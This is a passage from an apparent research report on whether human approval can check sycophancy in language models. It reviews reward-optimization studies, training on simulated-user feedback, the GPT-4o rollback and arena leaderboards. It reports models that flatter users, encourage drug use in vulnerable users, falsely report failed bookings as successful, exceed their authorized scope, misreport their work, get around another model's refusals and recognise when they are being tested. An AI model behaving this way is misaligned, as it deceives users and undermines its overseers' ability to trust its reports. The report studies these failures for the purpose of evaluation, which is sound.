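Suppose, for example, that the starting policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, and that all agreeing responses earn one reward and all corrections earn another. The share of raters who prefer agreement then determines the gap between the two rewards.

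| Raters who prefer agreement | Policy agrees, β = 1 | Policy agrees, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 56% | 35% | 83% |

When the penalty is weak, a preference of 56 to 44 for agreement raises agreement from 30% to 83%, and an equal preference against it nearly eliminates it. A preference of that size is about the largest effect that any feature had in the 2023 analysis. So a small bias matters a great deal, but the mathematics does not require it to favour agreement.

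When rewards vary within each group, the highest ones count most. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses score 0.2 below the corrections, while the most persuasive 10% score 0.5 above them. Agreeing responses then score lower on average, and under light optimization (β = 1) their share falls from 30% to 28%. Under heavy optimization (β = 0.1) it rises to 87%, because the policy concentrates on the persuasive responses. A developer who tested only light optimization would wrongly expect heavy optimization to reduce agreement.

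For light optimization, only the average rewards matter, and Shapira and colleagues trace these back to the raters. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreement has the higher average reward when the log-odds of preferring it, averaged over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, are positive. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without giving it the higher average reward. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs and only 5% do in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

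To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions from the 2023 tests and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, which fits with earlier experiments in which some forms of sycophancy fell. However, the researchers had asked a model to write each response in one style or the other, so the 30–40% rate could differ for a policy's ordinary responses.

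Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with persuasive outliers it is about 0.27 at β = 0.1, which brings the share back to 30%. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy below its starting level. Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. It also depends on a detector that can recognize agreement and on someone knowing which beliefs are false. The detector then becomes part of the training target, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors, for instance by implying agreement without stating it.

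They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. A user who states a misconception presumably believes it, while a hired rater may not. They did not test this, but it is a reason for particular concern about training on user feedback.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

Developers have reasons to want user feedback, since it is free and reflects what users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on it could do. They simulated users with language models and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds.

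The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and liked responses that supported it. In the second, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and had a good experience if they did. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their views. In the fourth, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see.

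The model at first behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence, leaving out the risks of harmful actions, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. In the booking task it reported that failed bookings had succeeded. This resembles the hidden installation errors that Lang and colleagues analysed in theory, except that the model learned to misreport the failure instead of suppressing a log message.

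Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran that task with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them rewarded this behavior, the model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held with less obvious cues.

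This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see an average of two from the susceptible 2%, and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. Asking users doesn't help either, because the susceptible ones are satisfied.

Standard benchmarks did not reliably reveal the harm either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two of the 2023 sycophancy tests or on a test of toxic language, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, there was no difference in scores. The benchmarks were held out from training, but they missed the harm because they did not contain the situations in which the model had learned to misbehave.

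Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the filtering model to detect.

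The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad behaviour, and they admit that some of the set-up is unrealistic, especially the good experiences after harmful choices. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would give such feedback, but it does show that a small share can be enough to teach a model the bad behaviour if the model can identify them. A model has less opportunity to single out hired raters, because it normally has no information about the person who will judge its response.

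### How people rate flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people approve of sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers decide who was in the wrong. The readers had blamed the poster in every case. Participants then saw an AI response that either defended the poster or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

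| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

A developer who compared the two versions by participants' ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one. Participants seemed unaware of the flattery and described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other one. The effects were similar across personalities and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to a vulnerable minority.

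The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that participants' judgment got worse, because Reddit's readers had given a verdict that did not depend on the participant. There was no such verdict for people's own conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right and had good reason to be less willing to apologize. The comparison model was also not neutral, because it had instructions to find fault with participants. They may have rated it lower partly because they disliked unfair criticism, so a balanced adviser might have been rated closer to the other model or no lower.

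Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Participants again preferred the sycophantic models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the effect on their judgment persisted when the response had a neutral, machine-like tone and when they were told that it came from an AI.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective. Nearly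 half of the participants preferred the neutral or challenging AI, so approval does not always favor sycophancy.

Asking people about sycophancy may reveal a problem that asking them about quality misses, even when the same person answers both questions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots for sycophancy and scored the highly sycophantic ones 2.32 standard deviations above the others, a very large difference. Evidently people can recognize strong flattery when asked about it, though milder flattery might be harder to notice. The question would also stop being an independent check if developers trained on the answers.

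Sycophantic conversations do not always make people's choices worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot similar to ChatGPT on 30 decision tasks. Talking to the chatbot made participants' choices less polarized, even though it was sycophantic on average. The harm found in personal disputes may not extend to other kinds of decisions, especially if a chatbot that favors the user's side still mentions points for the other side.

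### Sycophancy before preference training

All of this suggests that approval rewards sycophancy, but not that training on approval is its main source. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows each model's sycophancy scores after it had learned to imitate example responses, after preference training, and on release.

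| Test | Model | After imitation | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
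| | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% in OLMo 3, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. Evidently, rewards that don't come from people's preferences can also leave a model more sycophantic.

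Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three models, the imitation data activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. But within the preference data, the chosen responses activated it more than the rejected ones in all three models. This agrees with the 2023 finding that comparisons favour agreement, although the effect on the final scores was small or absent.

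These results do not fully rule out human approval as a source of sycophancy. Stronger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the imitation examples. A small model that copies them may inherit sycophancy that RLHF created in the commercial models. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the commercial developers don't publish their training recipes. As a preliminary check, they scored a set of human preferences from Stanford University and found that it activated the sycophantic direction less than either the imitation or the preference data.

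Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because some measured whether a model shifts towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and others whether it gives up a correct answer when the user merely objects. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. All the base models, which had learned only to predict text, shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But the base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it. After further training, every model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

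Preference training does not consistently make models more likely to give in to objections. In Tülu 3, this behavior was most common after the imitation stage and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage. The effect apparently depends on the data and methods each developer used.

Yao and colleagues also explain why a falling rate of changed answers can be misleading. A model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion's influence exceeds the model's lead, which is how strongly it favoured its own answer beforehand. For example, a suggestion worth 3 on a log-odds scale changes the answer if the lead is 2. If training increases the lead to 5, the same suggestion has just as much influence but no longer changes the answer. Later training increased these leads for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model can look less sycophantic simply because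 it has become harder to correct.

The two studies' results differ on how base models compare with the same models after imitation training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the base models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time, and each model did so less often after imitation training. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that included justifications and citations, and had another model judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer directly from the model's probabilities. Base models often produce malformed conversations, which makes either method harder to trust at that stage.

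A developer can also cause sycophancy by training for a trait that sounds harmless. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after training for warmth, asking each question with and without a false belief from the user. The difference in errors between the two versions of the question measures the effect of the user's belief. Many users like warmth, but a developer could train for it without collecting any preferences.

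The origin of sycophancy matters to a developer who wants to remove it, because the model may have learned it before a penalty is applied in preference training. The origin matters less to the value of approval as a check, because a user who likes being told they are right will approve of a sycophantic model whether it learned this from raters, example responses or the internet. RLHF makes the problem worse where it increases sycophancy, but stopping RLHF would not make such a user's approval reliable.

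### How recent models score

The newest open models in these comparisons are still sycophantic on release. As the table shows, they sided with the user's stated opinion in over 90% of cases (50% would be neutral) and abandoned correct answers in 43–68%. The tests use different scales, so the numbers are not comparable. The models tested also have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

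Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models between March and August 2025, including the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The version of GPT-4o they tested predated the April 2025 update that drew public complaints about excessive flattery. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster. When responding to general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions far more often than human advisers did. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so they are a standard for how people usually give advice, not for what advice is correct.

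The ELEPHANT benchmark avoids some of this dependence on human verdicts by presenting the same moral conflict from each party's side. According to *When the market asks no price*, language models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. A developer can see a problem with that without knowing who was right, because the models' verdict changed with the person asking. Each user might still have approved of the answer they received.

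## Deployed systems and public rankings

Developers of commercial assistants can count real users' reactions instead of simulating them. They seldom publish the details, but OpenAI did in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users' approval was part of both the update's training reward and its pre-release test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April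 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

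An invented example shows how small changes can add up in this way. Suppose the total reward is w times the primary signal plus (1 − w) times the other signals. A flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on the others. The starting policy flatters 30% of the time, and the KL penalty strength is β = 0.1.

| Weight on the primary signal (w) | Flattering reply's advantage in reward | Share of flattering replies at the optimum |
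|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.28 | 3% |
| 0.7 | −0.17 | 7% |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | 19% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 41% |

If three changes each lower the weight by 0.1, each one alone raises flattery from 3% to 7%, and a developer testing them separately might miss or accept that increase. All three together raise it to 41%.

### The checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of review. The table shows how the April update did in each.

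| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced model designers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
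| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to some users while others keep the old one, then compares the two groups. If the company assigns users at random, any difference beyond chance is due to the version. An A/B test fits the engineering definition of validation very well, because the company observes the product being used by the people it is for.

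The measures in OpenAI's test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two responses, and usage patterns. The ratings were the same kind of signal that the update had added to the training reward. Although the test used new conversations, it kept the same criterion, so it could not show that users give a thumbs-up to flattery.

The other two measures were not much more independent. In the experiments on flattering advice, sycophancy raised both ratings and willingness to return, so it could explain a rise in usage as well as a rise in approval.

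OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests did not have the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. More detailed thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would not have helped much. Suppose that 5% of conversations involve personal advice, and that approval in them rises from 70% to 85% because the new model flatters people. In all other conversations, it rises from 70% to 72% because the answers are better. Overall approval then rises by 2.65 points, with more than a quarter of the increase due to flattery. A breakdown by topic would make personal advice look like the area that the update improved most.

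### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They knew the Model Spec well, and they could judge flattering replies to questions that weren't about their own lives. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their subjective doubts and the favourable numbers, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

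In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its "vibe checks", the company's informal name for expert testing. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and says that researchers naturally trust what they can measure more than a feeling.

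Whether the decision was reasonable depends on how independent the A/B test was. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. An update that testers doubt then has an 18% chance of being bad. If 90% of good updates and only 20% of bad ones pass the A/B test, a pass lowers that chance to 5%, and launching looks sensible. But if training has made bad updates as popular as good ones, a pass leaves the chance at 18%.

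These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. If testers have doubts about nearly every update, ignoring their doubts in April was a smaller mistake than it now seems.

### What exposed the problem

User feedback helped OpenAI notice the fault after the release, which suggests that users' reactions still had some value after training on approval. The company mentions early usage, internal signals and feedback, but not how much each contributed. The reaction was also very public, and Lambert calls it a "reasonable yet huge backlash".

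Public complaints may have worked because they differ from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People can post a flattering reply for readers who aren't the ones being praised, and can explain what is wrong with it, while a thumbs-down leaves the developer to guess. A full release also reaches many more people than a small test, including some who dislike flattery enough to complain.

However, this check worked only after the model was in general use. It would probably be less effective against faults that users cannot see, such as false confidence on a technical subject, or faults that affect only a small group who are happy with them.

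### What one company's account can establish

The account is good evidence that approval failed as a check in this case, whatever caused the sycophancy. Users in the test seemed to like the model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because of how it behaved.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about the cause. The company presents its explanation as an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part". It describes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect. It also gives no figures for the A/B test or the weights of the different signals.

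Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to overoptimize. This inference fits the experiments on overoptimization, but OpenAI does not describe such a model. User memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

People have also disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Lambert reports that some respected members of the AI community think the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. He thinks it was an error in training and evaluation, and says people who train models' behaviour have told him that keeping users engaged is not among their immediate concerns. Those conversations are informal evidence, and OpenAI's own account is unlikely to settle the question.

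OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and company researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance. This was partly a failure of verification, because nobody checked the product against that part of the specification. The users who tried the product liked it, but it broke the company's own rules, which is the reverse of what happened with Boehm's order-processing system.

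For the same reason, the case cannot show whether a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. A test with fixed questions might have missed behaviour that depended on memory or long conversations.

### The promises and later system cards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

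OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, reported on sycophancy. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during training. GPT-5's main chat model then did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o on the company's offline test. The training probably helped users, but because the score was now a training target, a good result on a similar test is weaker evidence than it would have been before. OpenAI would need another test, such as independent readers' judgments of real conversations, to confirm the improvement.

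By 2026, OpenAI was testing related behaviours. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which the simulated user reacted to what the model wrote, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. These tests are closer to the conditions of the April failure than fixed questions are. But none of the card's sections on health, hallucinations or alignment has sycophancy as its heading, and a model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

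The card also shows a more careful use of user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often the new model made any error or repeated the flagged one. Users' complaints helped the company find difficult cases, but their approval did not determine the score. The method still leaves out errors that no user noticed, including persuasive ones, which matter most to the subject of this report.

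OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to document smaller changes. Its *Deployment safety* page lists cards or addenda for incremental updates, including two in October 2026 for models in the GPT-6 family.

### Rankings based on public votes

An A/B test compares two versions of one company's product, but buyers and journalists often want to compare products from different companies. One popular source is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors vote between two models, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation should not affect the result.

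The site turns votes into scores with the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A 100-point lead in the ranking means that voters should prefer the leading model about 64% of the time. The formula that converts the lead into this percentage is the same, apart from the scale, as the one developers use to fit reward models. A reward model scores responses while the ranking scores models, but if voters like long, confident or flattering answers, both will reward such answers.

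The votes have also served as training data, including for Wen and colleagues' general reward model. A developer who trains a model on these votes and then quotes its rank has used the same source of approval to train the model and to validate it.

A company can tune a model to the ranking without training on votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined data from the site and found that companies could test several private variants at once without having to publish or identify them all afterwards. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta on the main ranking, which they consider a conservative figure, and 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images.

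### Choosing the best of many variants

Picking the highest-scoring variant is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of single responses. How much it distorts a ranking depends on why that variant scored highest.

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. This makes the variant appear to be preferred 53% of the time over an equally good opponent, which may be enough to change its place near the top of a crowded ranking. The advantage would disappear if the site then collected new votes on the chosen variant and discarded the old ones.

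Now suppose that the variants also differ in how much voters really like them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner's measured score will be about 28 points above the variants' average, and half of that lead will remain when new votes are collected. Those 14 points reflect a real difference in approval, but more votes cannot show whether voters prefer the winner because it is more accurate or because its style is more ingratiating.

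Singh and colleagues also simulated companies testing many variants in parallel, and found that this could rapidly change the top of the ranking. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on 4 March 2025. The simulation shows that selection among variants could explain such changes, but so could the release of two strong models at about the same time. Their audit of the private variants is stronger evidence because it does not rely on assumptions about how companies behave.

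Singh and colleagues also have a possible conflict of interest. Lambert notes that Cohere Labs led the study, and Cohere develops models that compete with those in the ranking. This is a reason to check their interpretation, though others can verify the count of variants against the site's data.

LMArena replied that a company is not treated unfairly when another company chooses to submit more models. It invited all developers to submit more models and improve their performance on human preference. This responds to the complaint about unequal treatment, but equal access would not make the ranking an independent check. If every company tuned its models to the votes, high scores might become weaker evidence of quality for all of them, even if the competition were fair.

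### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it quoted a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena added the public version to the ranking, where it initially placed 32nd, and updated its rules to prevent similar confusion.

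The voters may have had good reasons to prefer the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence about a different model. NASA's acceptance checks on each flight unit guard against a related mistake, because a successful test of one design is weak evidence about a unit built to a different one.

The gap of 30 places also suggests that tuning for conversation can strongly affect a model's rank without a new base model, but it does not show how much of the gain came from better answers. Some rankings, including a version of LMArena's, adjust statistically for length and formatting to separate their effects from those of content. This corrects only for features the analyst measures, and flattery and unwarranted confidence are harder to measure than length or formatting.

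### A release stopped by internal tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on how it told users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

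The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. It had also become better at completing complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its limits with letting it work through obstacles.

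Approval is a poor way to find this balance. A user who receives a finished report may not know that the model used a service it had no permission to use. A user may also be more satisfied with a false claim that the model ran a test than with an honest admission that the test failed. In the experiments with simulated users, a chatbot learned to make similar false claims about failed bookings. To detect such behavior, someone has to compare the model's account with a record of its actions.

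OpenAI has not made public which tests led to the decision. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not name them. OpenAI also has not made public whether the tests guided the model's training, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were held-out checks.

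OpenAI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at least give examples of such checks. One test measures how often an agent tries to get around another AI model's refusal to permit an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Another measures how often the agent looks for a way around a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, so neither could have been a training target for that model.

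The same tests would be less independent for GPT-6.1 Astra, even if OpenAI never trained on them directly, because developers who knew the earlier results could have chosen training data or methods with them in mind. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures on a particular test may still ignore restrictions elsewhere. An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this caution. It found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorized attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

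The decision to shelve the model shows that internal tests can stop a launch, which is what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update. The tests' accuracy is unconfirmed, because there was no public release to compare the results with. OpenAI has not said whether it also ran user tests, so it is unclear whether it shelved the model despite favourable ones.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the base model and planned to find the cause of the problems, then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This is sensible if it makes the model more honest. But if the reward uses the same tests as later evaluations, or close copies, passing those tests will be weaker evidence of honesty, and OpenAI will need new ones.

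OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

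GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work, one of the areas that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have judged its omissions less serious than false claims. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard for release.

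## Tests of checks kept out of training

The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update could not show how often such doubts are right. Most checks on commercial models have this weakness, because nobody knows exactly which faults the models have. Researchers can avoid it by setting tasks with known answers, or by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. A good replacement for human approval would use different prompts, judges or criteria, catch failures that approval misses, and keep catching them after developers had acted on its results.

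### Ratings after the outcome

A person who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings become more useful once the rater knows the outcome. In its main setting, an online shop sells three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can learn the products' features only by asking a chatbot. The customer then buys one product or none.

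This set-up has a true objective that does not depend on approval. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two 8K televisions cost $800 and $1,000, buying the $1,000 one scores 0.8.

The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings from immediately after the conversation and another on ratings from after the customer had made a decision and learned something about the result, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Training used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, instead of real customers. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose between conversations.

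When ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero, meaning the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When ratings came after the outcome, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

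| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. The same people gave the second rating to the same conversations, but it differed by more than a point, so the new information about the outcome must have exposed the fault.

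The first rating correlated with the true score for the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome (p = 0.0005), but had no detectable correlation with it for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). This is what one would expect if training on immediate approval makes that approval less informative. The human study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it did not measure this effect directly.

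The second rating was a held-out check only for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. It closely resembled the other chatbot's training target, so the true score is better evidence that the other chatbot improved. Even the true score is not fully independent, because it depends largely on whether the product met the requirement, which customers also learned before giving their second rating.

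The main limitation is that the outcomes in training were simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to mislead customers, because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot tells them. But training could still teach the chatbot to recommend products that the simulation overrates, even if it describes them honestly. This matters little when the simulation can look up the relevant facts, such as a television's resolution, but it would matter more for advice about a career or a marriage, where nobody has a list of right answers and the real outcome may take years to appear.

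### Help from a second model

Some claims can't be checked against a later outcome, so another approach is to help the rater judge them now. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that each model will expose the other's misleading arguments. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether right or wrong. A consultancy judge is in much the same position as an RLHF rater assessing one persuasive response.

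*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two formats on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life", and recruited 507 people across five experiments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after the judges received help.

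| Claims | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy on both sets of claims, but a single adviser did not. The COVID-19 study also found that a single adviser tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, so a developer who relied on their confidence would have wrongly concluded that the adviser had improved their judgments.

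Even after a debate, individual judges in the newer study were wrong more than 40% of the time. They had started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. The group with a single adviser started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each. The COVID-19 study provides stronger evidence on this comparison because its ten-point difference was statistically significant.

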